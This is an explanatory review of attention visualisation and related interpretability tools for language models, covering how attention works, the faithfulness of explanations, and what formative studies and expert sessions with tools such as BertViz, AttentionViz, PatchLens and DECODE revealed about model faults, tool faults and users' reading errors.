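# User feedback on attention visualisations as a way to debug and evaluate interpretability tools for language models

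## What attention visualisations show and what debugging means

Interpretability tools help people examine how a language model gets from its input to its output. Many of them display *attention*, the weights that determine how much the model draws on other words of its input as it processes a given word. Toolmakers usually evaluate an attention visualisation by having users, often a handful of machine learning researchers, try it and then asking what they saw and whether it would help them debug a model. A user's comment may reflect the model, the tool or the user's own understanding, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of what the displayed numbers represent.

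### The attention mechanism

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that carry information from one token position to another. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The brown capybara is sleeping now". Attention should be strong between "capybara" and "is" (subject and verb) and between "brown" and "capybara" (adjective and noun), but weak between "brown" and "now". Because words can be related in different ways, a layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of weights. The small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. BERT-Large,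 the larger version of Google's BERT (2018), has 384.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Queries and keys determine how much one position draws on another, and values hold the information that moves. To find the weights for one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every position within reach: multiply the two vectors element by element and add up the results. In GPT-2 a token can reach only itself and earlier tokens, in BERT the whole input. The formula is

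attention weights = softmax(*q*·*k* / √*d*)

where *d* is the number of elements in each query or key, 64 in the small GPT-2. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose a token's scaled scores against three positions are 2, 1 and 0. (With *d* at 64, the raw dot products would be 16, 8 and 0.) The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the sum of the three value vectors, weighted in those proportions. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the sentence is a good match.

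Attention weights do not show the value vectors or why a score was high. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends after a second "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". Their earlier analysis traced this to attention on the first "Sally", which they say is not a useful explanation because it does not explain why the model drew on that token and no other.

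### Types of display

Most displays show one input at a time. A line display writes the sentence in two columns and connects each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. It is useful for seeing what a particular word attends to in a particular head. A heatmap shows the same weights as a matrix of coloured cells, which makes the pattern across a whole sentence easier to see. *VisQA* (2021), a tool for vision-language models, uses heatmaps because they avoid clutter and can combine several heads in one picture. Yeh and colleagues considered heatmaps for text but chose lines, which they thought were more readable for longer sentences.

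When a model has 144 heads or more, the user first has to work out which ones to look at. A grid of thumbnails, with one row per layer and one cell per head, shows the rough shape of every pattern at once, so unusual heads stand out.

Scatterplots of queries and keys show what an attention head does across many inputs. Yeh and colleagues ran 200 sentences at a time through BERT and GPT-2, collected about 10,000 query and key vectors for each head, and plotted them so that queries lie near the keys with which they have a high dot product. Distance and dot product can rank pairs differently when vectors differ in length, so they first shifted the keys and rescaled both sets of vectors without changing any attention weights. The rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. Projecting the vectors onto a flat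 plot adds some further distortion.

Some later tools add to the raw weights or condense them. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) places a second map beside the attention map to show how much each token contributes through the head, because attention weights "might not reflect influences properly". A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. *OPRA-Vis* (2025), a system for assessing relationships between organisations and the public, adds up attention between sentences. Users can see which sentences of a prompt the model drew on as it wrote its reasoning, then edit the prompt and compare the new result.

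### BertViz

The best-known line display is BertViz, which Vig (2019) demonstrated on BERT and GPT-2 in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Vig adapted a tool that Llion Jones had written in 2017 for an earlier kind of transformer, and presented one version at a 2019 workshop on debugging machine learning models. BertViz has three views. The attention-head view is a line display for one or more heads of a layer, with a colour for each head and filters for single tokens. The model view is a grid of all heads. The neuron view shows the calculation for one chosen token, with the query, the keys, their element-by-element products, the dot products and the softmax weights arranged from left to right.

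Vig paired each view with a use case. The models date from 2018 and 2019, but later toolmakers have made the same kinds of claim. The first case concerns gender bias. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and began the next one with "She" or "He". The model's continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor. In the attention-head view, Vig found a head that seemed to link pronouns to people. In that head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", and "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model may encode gender bias and that the head may be one source of it. The evidence comes from two prompts and one head, and Vig did not alter the head to see whether the continuations would change.

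Vig's second case was paraphrase detection, the task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The heads that matter most for this task connect the two sentences, and they have a recognisable cross-hatched shape in the model view. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), an earlier paper on the same tool, has a different second case, in which the grid showed that many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token of the text. Vig interpreted this as *null attention*, meaning that a head puts its weight there when the pattern it responds to is absent, because its weights must still sum to 1.

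The third case links individual elements of the vectors, which Vig calls neurons, to a behaviour. In one GPT-2 head, the attention weight decreased steadily with distance. The neuron view showed nearly identical queries for all tokens except the first, so the content of the text had little effect on the weights. A few neurons seemed to produce most of the decrease. Vig suggested that changing those neurons could make the model attend over longer distances for scientific prose and shorter ones for children's stories.

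Only the bias case is about a fault. The others show where to look or how a pattern arises, and the proposed repairs were not carried out. Vig worked through every case without outside participants, so the papers do not show whether others would have found the same patterns or drawn the same conclusions.

### Model faults, tool faults and reading errors

"Debugging" can refer to two activities. Someone can use the display to find a *model fault*, an error or unwanted behaviour in the language model. For example, a researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed hoped to catch a model "looking at the wrong thing, even if the result is correct". The tool's maker can also use people's reactions to find a *tool fault*, an error in the tool that makes its display misrepresent the model.

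Tool faults can be ordinary. According to the BertViz page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, users write a few lines of code that run the model, extract the attention weights, convert the token numbers back into text and pass both to the display. If the list of tokens were shifted by one place, the display would look normal, but every line would end at the wrong word. A scatterplot can also mislead even when the code is correct, by placing a query close to a key that gets little weight.

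A *reading error* is a wrong conclusion that a user draws from a correct display. For example, a user who sees the thick lines that null attention draws to the first word may well decide that this word matters to the sentence. Users can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a strange pattern as noise. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe one such pattern in *HeadVis*, a link from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". They found that an earlier head had placed information about Zambia at the "a", which explained the link.

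Suppose a user of a GPT-2 visualisation complains that a pronoun attends to the first word of the text instead of a person's name. The model may fail to connect the pronoun with the name, or the tool may have paired weights with the wrong tokens. The chosen head may also have nothing to do with pronouns, in which case the user is looking at null attention. The complaint would be the same in each case, so finding the cause requires comparing the drawn lines with the raw weights, testing whether the model handles such pronouns correctly in its output, and then looking at other heads.

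Whether a misunderstanding is a tool fault or a reading error also depends on the display's legend. A user who takes colours labelled "attention weight" to show influence on the answer has misread the display. If the legend labels the same colours "importance", the tool is at fault, at least where weight and influence differ.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with words that people have marked, or by asking people directly.

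An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its sentences may read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A classifier of film reviews, for example, might have learned to call a review positive whenever it contains an exclamation mark. A heatmap that highlighted only the exclamation mark would be faithful, though most people would find it absurd. It would also reveal the fault to someone debugging the classifier, and a toolmaker who tuned the display until it looked sensible would hide that fault.

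Better performance by users does not show that a visualisation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see it would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the colours have no connection with how the model reached its answer. They still consider usefulness worth measuring for its own sake.

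They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will differ from it on some inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) agrees and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. An interview does not meet that condition if users can only admire a display or request more features. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) reports that methods may be able to achieve both faithfulness and plausibility, although many researchers assume a trade-off. However, it judged plausibility against explanations from GPT-4, which are weak evidence of what human users find convincing.

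### Why toolmakers ask users

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They reason that a person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model, and that for the same reason nobody can write out the correct explanations to test against. Their argument goes a little too far for attention displays, because parts of these displays have known right answers. The attention weights for a token must add up to 1, and a GPT-2 token cannot attend to a later one. If a GPT-2 display shows a token attending to a later one, a user can recognise a fault in the tool without any theory of the model, and a program could find it too.

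No answer key exists for what an attention head actually does, because nobody designed the heads and their patterns came out of training. A head may also play different roles on different prompts, and Kamath and colleagues label heads only for the prompt under study. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. So toolmakers ask people who know such models well whether the patterns make sense and seem useful. Even with an answer key, they would need to test the tool with users to learn whether anyone can operate it.

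Different kinds of evidence suit different questions. Formative studies, done while a tool is being developed, can reveal what users need and what confuses them. Expert sessions, in which specialists try a tool or watch a demonstration, show what they notice and how they interpret it, while accounts from everyday work show whether people keep using the tool. Controlled experiments can measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the tool than without it. If the experimenters plant a fault in the model, they can also check whether participants identify it correctly. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, which can be done without participants.

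## Feedback gathered while a tool is being built

Developers run some formative studies before they build a tool, to learn how people work and what gets in their way. They run others on an early version, while it is still easy to change. The groups are small, and the results are mostly remarks and observed difficulties. T3-Vis, a tool for people who train transformers, displays attention among other things. PatchLens, DECODE and ExCritique display other parts of a model or explanations of its answers, but their developers give fuller accounts of users' criticisms.

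### The steps of a formative study

Recruitment determines whose needs the tool will serve, so researchers often screen volunteers first. *Vibe Analysis* (2026), a study of how data visualisation practitioners use language models, distributed a survey through the Data Visualization Society, then interviewed 18 people in eight countries with questions that built on the survey. Such volunteers probably care more about the topic than their colleagues do, so a tool designed around them may suit others less well.

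The interviews usually cover which tools people currently use, where they lose time and how they check a result. People answer such questions from memory, so some researchers also watch them work. In the formative study for *MUSE* (2026), a tool for steering AI systems that do data science, each participant did two tasks with two existing systems while thinking aloud, and was then interviewed. The researchers varied which system was used for which task, so that a hard task would not always count against the same system. Yeh and colleagues likewise interviewed researchers before building AttentionViz.

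The developers then look for recurring themes in the notes and turn them into requirements, which state what the tool must let a user do. If several researchers say they never know which of 144 attention heads to open, the requirement might be that the tool ranks heads by their importance to the task. Other developers could hear the same remarks and decide on a search function instead. Developers can only find out which is better by testing the tool once it is built.

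For that test, developers can return to the same people. *Lexara* (2026) is a toolkit for evaluating language models that help users analyse data through conversation and charts. Six participants from its formative study used the finished toolkit for two weeks. They ran 38 experiments with their own data and prompts, kept a structured diary and discussed it in an hour-long interview. Returning participants can judge whether a tool meets the need they described, but they are less useful for finding out what would confuse a newcomer. Developers who revise a tool after such a test may therefore want to try the next version on new users.

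### T3-Vis

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *T3-Vis*, describe a tool for researchers who fine-tune transformers, meaning that they train an existing model further for a particular task. They began by interviewing five researchers in natural language processing (NLP). The main question was open-ended: if a visualisation tool could speed up their fine-tuning, what information would they like to see and explore? Li and colleagues combined the answers with a survey of recent literature and arrived at five requirements:

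- **Hidden states:** let users explore the vectors that the model computes for its input.
- **Attention patterns:** let users examine what each attention head responds to, such as grammar or position.
- **Head importance:** show which heads matter for the task and what happens when a user removes one.
- **Other explanations:** show the importance of input tokens by methods other than attention.
- **Training dynamics:** help users find texts that played a particular role in training, such as those the model never learned to classify.

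From these they derived nine questions the tool should help answer, including which heads are important and whether the dataset contains wrong labels. The method has two weaknesses. The interview question presupposes that a visualisation would help. The requirements also merge the interviews with the literature, so a reader cannot tell whether the five researchers wanted to see attention heads or the topic came from the papers.

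The resulting interface has a scatterplot in which each point is one text, a table of the texts, a grid of attention heads and a view of a single text. The grid can display each head's weights as a heatmap or show its importance score, an estimate of how much the model's error would rise without that head. Users can remove a head with a click and see what changes for the selected text.

Li and colleagues then held a focus group with 20 NLP researchers who regularly work with transformers. They presented the design, demonstrated it on an example and collected comments in an open discussion. Most of the praise was for the attention display, especially on long documents. When a user clicks a word, T3-Vis shades the other words according to their attention weights, whereas BertViz draws lines between two columns of words. The praise does not necessarily conflict with Yeh and colleagues' preference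 for lines over heatmaps, since a news article is much longer than a sentence and T3-Vis shades the text itself rather than a matrix of cells.

Some participants worried that the scatterplot loses information, since texts that appear close together may be far apart in the model. Li and colleagues agreed that the possible harm to users' analysis needed further study. To find out whether the tool has this fault, someone would have to measure how well the plot preserves the original distances. Participants also thought that the interface needed work before it could handle large datasets, and that it would be more useful for classification than for tasks without a clear measure of success.

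The focus group watched the developers demonstrate the tool, but nobody in the group operated it. A demonstration by developers follows a path that works, so participants would not have discovered a confusing control or a view that fails on their own data. A few said they would like to try T3-Vis on their own tasks, which shows only that they were interested. In the preprint, Li and colleagues conclude that the focus group and two case studies showed that the interface was effective. The comments support the weaker claim that specialists found the design promising and could name some of its limits.

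In the case studies, researchers actually used the tool, though they came from the same group. Some examined a summariser that picks out the most informative sentences of news articles. In its most important heads, tokens tended to attend to other occurrences of the same word. For example, "photo" put almost all its weight on other instances of "photo". Other researchers looked for errors in a classifier that sorts questions into ten topics. They found that misclassified texts far from any cluster in the scatterplot often had wrong labels, while those inside a cluster of correct predictions were more likely to indicate a fault in the model. The model filed one text about available jobs in Michigan under Sport instead of Business & Finance, which the researchers attributed to job titles such as "hockey player" and "football player".

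This is a believable model fault, and it suggests a remedy, such as giving the model more information about the structure of a text. However, Li and colleagues found it with a gradient-based saliency map, which estimates how strongly the prediction responds to each word. They write that the model "attended" to the job titles, but the map did not show attention weights. The paper's clearest example of debugging is therefore not evidence for the attention display that the focus group had praised.

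### PatchLens: from complaints to changes

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) list the complaints they received about an early version of their browser tool and what they did about each. PatchLens lets people without a machine learning background look inside a language model using two techniques. *Logit lens* translates the model's internal state at each layer into the tokens it comes closest to, as if the model had to answer at that point. *Activation patching* copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's and checks whether the output changes. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but if a user copies in the right state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer becomes "Paris".

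Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school. The students worked through a programming notebook about logit lens and then explored a question of their own, while the researchers collected surveys and field notes. Nine of the ten who completed this part found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student wanted to see whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and prompted the model with "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was still unsure how to draw conclusions about the model in general from such a result.

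The workshop also revealed obstacles that specialists might not have noticed. Ten of the 13 students said they were "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and several asked for a display that followed the text token by token. Others were surprised that the model predicts a next token at every position, not just at the end. Some wanted to intervene in the model as well as observe it, so PatchLens includes activation patching. When the researchers asked for views on interpretability techniques, several students declined to give one or said they trusted logit lens because of their contact with the facilitators, a reason that gives developers no information about the display.

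Lincroft and colleagues identified five design challenges from the workshop, earlier research and the techniques themselves. One affects how complaints should be interpreted, because a result that informs a researcher may look like a malfunction to a beginner. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information was probably elsewhere, but a beginner cannot rule out a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

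They tested the first complete version in a pilot with ten philosophy graduate students from a later year of the same summer school. After a short introduction by an instructor, the students spent two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), on which users rate their agreement with ten statements to produce a score from 0 to 100. The mean was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. A mean from nine respondents is a rough signal that something is wrong, so the researchers read the students' written comments to find out what.

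| What participants said or had trouble with | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| They could not find their way around without outside guidance | Added a walkthrough inside the application |
| The control for skipping layers was unclear | Added a short explanation beside it |
| The orange fill on the final predicted token was unclear | Removed it |
| They had forgotten how the two techniques differ | Expanded the tutorial and linked explanations from each view |
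| Prompts that ended in a space produced misleading output | Corrected the spacing before the model receives the prompt |
| The interface looked crowded | Made the final prediction more prominent but kept the dense grid |
| They wanted to patch several places at once | Declined |

The developers refused two requests. They kept the grid dense so that users could see how a prediction develops across many layers at once, and they limited patching to one place because patching several would make results harder to interpret. Developers can learn from requests what users felt was missing, but if they grant every one, the added features can make the tool explain less.

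The problem with spaces was a real fault in the tool, which Lincroft and colleagues classify as a correctness bug and not a design fault. Many language models treat a space as part of the token that follows it, so " Rome" with its leading space is a single token. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue from an unusual position and may produce something odd. Users rarely notice a space at the end of a line, so they would take the odd output as the model's response to the sentence they meant to type. Two students lost confidence in the tool after this happened. The developers learned from their comments that something was wrong, but had to find the cause themselves. An automatic test that ran each prompt with and without a final space could have caught the bug before the pilot.

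A later version averaged 59.1 in an experiment, but Lincroft and colleagues do not attribute the increase to their revisions, because the participants and setting had also changed.

### DECODE: checking machine-written explanations

The students could see that some of the output was strange, but a wrong explanation in fluent English gives users no such warning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given input. Each entry in the list is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. The study used Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder that turns the 3,584 numbers at one point in layer 31 into 16,384 features.

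Nobody can read 16,384 features by hand, so researchers have language models write an explanation for each one and other language models score the explanations. A low score may mean that the explanation is poor or that the feature doesn't represent any single concept. There are no correct explanations to compare against, so Kim and colleagues use agreement as a substitute, just as researchers analysing interviews compare several people's interpretations.

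For each feature, DECODE collects 20 passages of text that activate it, five from each of four levels of activation strength. Three language models each write an explanation of the feature, and each explanation receives three scores. The first measures whether a language model can use the explanation to identify which tokens activate the feature, and the second measures whether it can identify which passages do. The third numerically compares the meaning of the explanation with that of the passages. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5.

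To measure agreement, the program splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explanation has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so a wordy explanation does not count for more. With three explainers, the formulas are

group score = (number of explainers in the group − 1) / 2 × total weight of the group's phrases

agreement = sum of the group scores / 3

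Suppose each explainer writes two phrases, each with a weight of 0.5. All three mention mathematics, two also mention textbooks, and the third also mentions exams. The mathematics group scores 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, the textbook group scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the exam group scores 0 because only one explainer is in it. The agreement is 2 / 3, or about 0.67. If all three had agreed on both phrases, the agreement would have been 1.

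The user then works through three stages. In the first, the user compares pairs of similar features to find *incoherent splitting*, where two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. In the second, the user reads the activating passages, looks for a pattern and judges whether the explanations capture it. If they do, the feature is *well-explained*. In the third, the user assigns a cause to each remaining feature. *Missed syntax* means the explanations leave out a surface pattern in the text, such as a shared prefix. *Missed context* means they leave out a shared topic or tone. *Noisy activation* means the passages have no coherent pattern to explain. Splitting and noise are faults of the sparse autoencoder, while the two kinds of omission are faults of the explainers. This distinction matters because better prompts for the explainers cannot repair a feature that has no meaning.

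DECODE first suggests typical cases for the user to label, then cases its classifier is uncertain about, and finally cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. At every stage, the classifier learns from the user's labels and uses them to label the features the user has not inspected.

Three researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders tried the system in three-hour sessions. Each spent about two hours labelling and assigned 138 to 168 labels, which the classifier extended to all 16,384 features. The classifier rated 45 to 51 percent of features as well-explained, depending on the expert. Noisy activation was by far the most common fault, at 43 to 46 percent. The experts' totals for rarer faults differed widely. For missed syntax, one expert's total was 70 features and another's was 1,187.

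Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features, each of which at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the researchers spent about eight hours on this set and consulted explanations from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model that had labelled the same features independently. They measured the quality of the labels by macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases that the labels capture. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the five categories, and its maximum is 1.

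| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rules based on scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with labels extended by the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert using the system did barely better overall than rules with no human input, but made different errors. The rules flagged only 10 percent of the noisy features and classed 58 percent as well-explained, while the experts flagged 67 to 87 percent. Accepting a meaningless feature may be the worse mistake for someone who wants to rely on the explanations.

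The combined score of 0.62 tests the three experts' hand labels and voting, but not the classifier's labels on the other 16,151 features, because an expert had labelled every feature in the reference set by hand. The classifier's low scores may understate its accuracy, because the system deliberately gave experts difficult cases. The finding that noise is the main fault depends largely on the classifier's labels. All three experts reached this finding independently, which gives it some support, but they used the same features, classifier and default settings.

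The sessions also showed that agreement among the explainers was sometimes a poor guide. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activated a second feature. Each feature's explanation was accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only after reading the two side by side. For another feature, the explainers agreed on "missing". One expert read this before the passages, found few matches in them and rejected the explanation. The expert then looked more closely, found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed decisions on two more labels in this way, while the two experts who read the passages first did not have the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that users see the evidence before the consensus.

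Agreement is therefore only a proxy for truth. Language models can share the same biases, and Llama 3.1 70B both wrote explanations and scored them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human reference labels reflect one researcher's interpretation. The experts liked the system, and one who had done similar work in spreadsheets said it "would have been much more convenient". But the reference set revealed weaknesses in the extended labels that a satisfied user could not easily have noticed.

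### Needs named in the ExCritique interviews

Kim and colleagues took the tasks for their system from published methods. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) faced a similar problem but began with interviews. They wanted to help people evaluate the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers to questions about images. They interviewed nine people for 30 to 45 minutes each: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. Three of the nine did not evaluate explanations themselves but drew on experience with related work, such as judging translations.

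All nine participants said that automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations. Their main difficulty was knowing what a score meant. One said that the system should show how it had obtained the score. Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This tests plausibility, and it would lead users to trust scores that share their own mistakes. Participants also had far too many explanations to read, so they wanted to see the distribution of scores and then look at examples from different parts of it.

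The researchers Li and colleagues interviewed for T3-Vis also needed a tool that connected an overview of a dataset with single texts. But the resulting requirements were mostly about the model's internals, and did not include any justification of the tool's own numbers. The philosophy students in the PatchLens workshop needed help at an earlier stage, with reading a heatmap and designing an experiment. Some of these differences reflect the questions asked, since Li and colleagues asked specifically about fine-tuning.

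Hossain and colleagues responded to the request for evidence by displaying the steps behind each score, which allowed users to find faults in the scores themselves. In a test with 16 people, most of them doctoral students, five noticed a problem with the score for *contrastiveness*, which measures whether an explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The program hides the answer words in the explanation before computing this score, so that it cannot simply match them. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that mistook a black shirt for a white one. With the colours hidden, its explanation contained almost nothing to distinguish the answers, and it scored 0.001. The explanation was bad, but a good explanation of a shirt's colour would probably have scored low too.

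The same 16 people also worked with a spreadsheet-style interface with the same information. In ten minutes they flagged an average of 2.44 examples as potentially problematic with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. Nobody verified that the flagged examples contained errors, so the difference shows only that users raised more concerns, not that they were right more often. Their SUS usability ratings were slightly lower for ExCritique (69.7) than for the spreadsheet (72.5). A tool can evidently prompt more criticism without being easier to use, which is a reason not to treat an SUS score as a measure of value for debugging.

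### Sorting a complaint

Users also complain about attention displays outside formal studies. GitHub's *Issues* page for BertViz lists a request to hold the view on a single token and an error that occurs when input and output have different lengths. Ecosyste.ms' *jessevig/bertviz issues and pull requests* includes a report of a bug with T5, a model that reads one text and writes another. Error messages make it clear that the software has failed, but other complaints are harder to classify. In *Understanding what went wrong in attention*, a question on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a user wants to know where a model attended to irrelevant tokens when it "should have paid more attention" elsewhere, and doubts that BertViz can easily show this.

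Suppose a user of a tool that displays GPT-2's attention says, "This head looks at the wrong word." The sentence is "Maria met Tom before he left", and each word is one token. The user expected "he" to attend to "Tom", but the display shows a thick line from "he" to "met". The developer first needs the exact text, model version, layer and head. Without them, nobody can reproduce the display or explain the remark from an interview transcript.

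Checking the tool is usually the quickest step. The developer prints the tokens with their position numbers and the attention weights for "he", directly from the model. If the largest weight belongs to position 3, which is "Tom", the display has drawn the line to the wrong place. If it belongs to position 2, the display matches the numbers, but the numbers themselves may still be wrong. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a software library for studying transformers, includes automatic tests for this. They check that the outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1 and that changes to the model's internal state affect its output. Such tests matter because faults can appear without any change to the display. According to Dumas, an update to the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library changed the form in which some models return their internal states, causing silent bugs in many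 interpretability experiments. The tests in nnterp caught the problem on the first day.

A tool can pass these tests and still have errors. If its list of words were shifted by one place, it would pass all of them, since the weights themselves would be correct. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees. Some tools also run their own rewritten version of a model, which can differ slightly from the original, so the developer should compare the two models' outputs on the same sentence.

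If the weights are right, the developer tests whether the model understands the sentence. One way is to have it continue "Maria met Tom before he left. The person who left was" and compare the probabilities of "Tom" and "Maria". One sentence is weak evidence, so the test should use many names and reverse their order in half the cases. If the model reliably chooses the right person, the unexpected line is not evidence of a model fault in this task.

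If the model often chooses the wrong person, the model has a fault, but the head may not be involved. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that attention displays can suggest hypotheses, but only an intervention can establish which parts of a model drive its behaviour. The developer could switch the head off, or replace its output with its average over many texts, and repeat the test. If the error rate changes, the head affects the behaviour. If it doesn't, the cause is probably elsewhere, although another head may have compensated.

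The developer also asks why the user expected the head to link "he" to "Tom". Researchers have found heads that link pronouns to the people they refer to, so this is a reasonable expectation for some heads. This head may do something else, such as linking words to a nearby verb. The developer can run it on other sentences to see whether the link from "he" to "met" is part of a regular pattern. If it is, and the model handles pronouns correctly, the user has misread the display, perhaps because the tool didn't explain which heads to look at. Lincroft and colleagues addressed similar misunderstandings by putting explanations next to the displays, which could also work here.

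More than one answer can be right. The model might confuse Maria with Tom for reasons unrelated to this head. The user would then have found a real fault in the model by coincidence, because the line they relied on had no connection with it, and a developer would be wrong to record this as a success for the visualisation.

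## Expert sessions with finished attention visualisation tools

Once a tool is finished, its developers often invite a few specialists to try it or watch a demonstration, and include some of their comments in the paper introducing it. The developers are unlikely to change the basic design by this stage, and mainly want to know whether people outside the project can use the tool and whether it shows them anything interesting.

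### How a session works

The participants are usually machine learning researchers or doctoral students, because most attention tools assume that users know how a transformer works. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which introduces a tool for beginners, describes AttentionViz and similar systems as expert tools that often require deep knowledge of machine learning. Developers also tend to invite people they have consulted before. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) presents a tool for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them like the tokens of a sentence. Seven researchers with at least five years' experience in deep learning tried the tool in separate sessions, and five of them had helped define what it should do.

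Most sessions begin with a demonstration, which may include patterns the developers have already found. Participants then explore freely or follow a guided route, and some developers ask them to think aloud. A demonstration shows participants what to look for, so if they later agree that a pattern is interesting, that is weaker evidence than if they had found it themselves.

Asking users to think aloud can expose mistakes that their ratings of a tool's usefulness would not reveal. In the vision transformer study, one of the newcomers thought only three attention heads mattered to the model's prediction for one image. The display showed the effect of removing one head at a time, which ignores how heads depend on each other. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though the model needs at least one of them.

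Readers of a paper see only a selection of the experts' comments. Yeh and colleagues, for example, group the comments on AttentionViz by theme and attribute them to numbered experts, but do not explain how they recorded the sessions or chose what to quote. Developers have a reason to favour praise, so a list of complaints with the response to each would give readers more evidence for judging the tool.

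### The joint plot in AttentionViz

In an AttentionViz scatterplot, a query should appear near the keys it gives large weights to, but with the raw vectors it often doesn't. In some heads, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, far away. Yeh and colleagues bring the clusters together by adding the same vector *v* to every key. For a query *q*, this changes every score by the same amount, *q*·*v*, so the attention weights stay the same.

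Queries and keys can also differ greatly in length, or norm. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiply every query by a number *c* and divide every key by it. For example, the query (0.5, 1) and the key (4, 2) have a dot product of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4, but the key is four times as long as the query. If *c* is 2, the vectors become (1, 2) and (2, 1), which have the same length and still have a dot product of 4. Yeh and colleagues choose *c* so that distance follows the dot product as closely as possible, with most emphasis on pairs that are close together. A projection method then reduces the 64 dimensions to two or three.

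The opening screen shows the plots for all 144 heads in a grid. Users can enlarge one, colour its points by position in the sentence, and click a point to see a line display of the sentence it comes from. The shape of a plot often gives a clue to what the head does. In BERT, several heads in the third layer form spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured one by position and found that its tokens run along the spiral in sentence order. The line display confirmed that tokens in this head attend to the next token.

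### The AttentionViz interviews

Before building the tool, Yeh and colleagues interviewed four doctoral students and a professor, whom they call E1 to E5. They asked about current practices, difficulties in working with transformers, and how attention visualisations could help. As with T3-Vis, the last question assumed that a visualisation would be useful. The answers led to three goals:

- **Understand how attention informs the model's behaviour.** All five wanted this. E2 hoped it might help explain why language models fail at reasoning and mathematics.
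- **Compare attention heads.** Three wanted to find heads that they could edit or remove. If two heads behave alike, the model may not need both.
- **Find anomalies.** Four wanted to spot irregular behaviour, which could help with debugging. E3 said that training often fails for reasons that are hard to discover.

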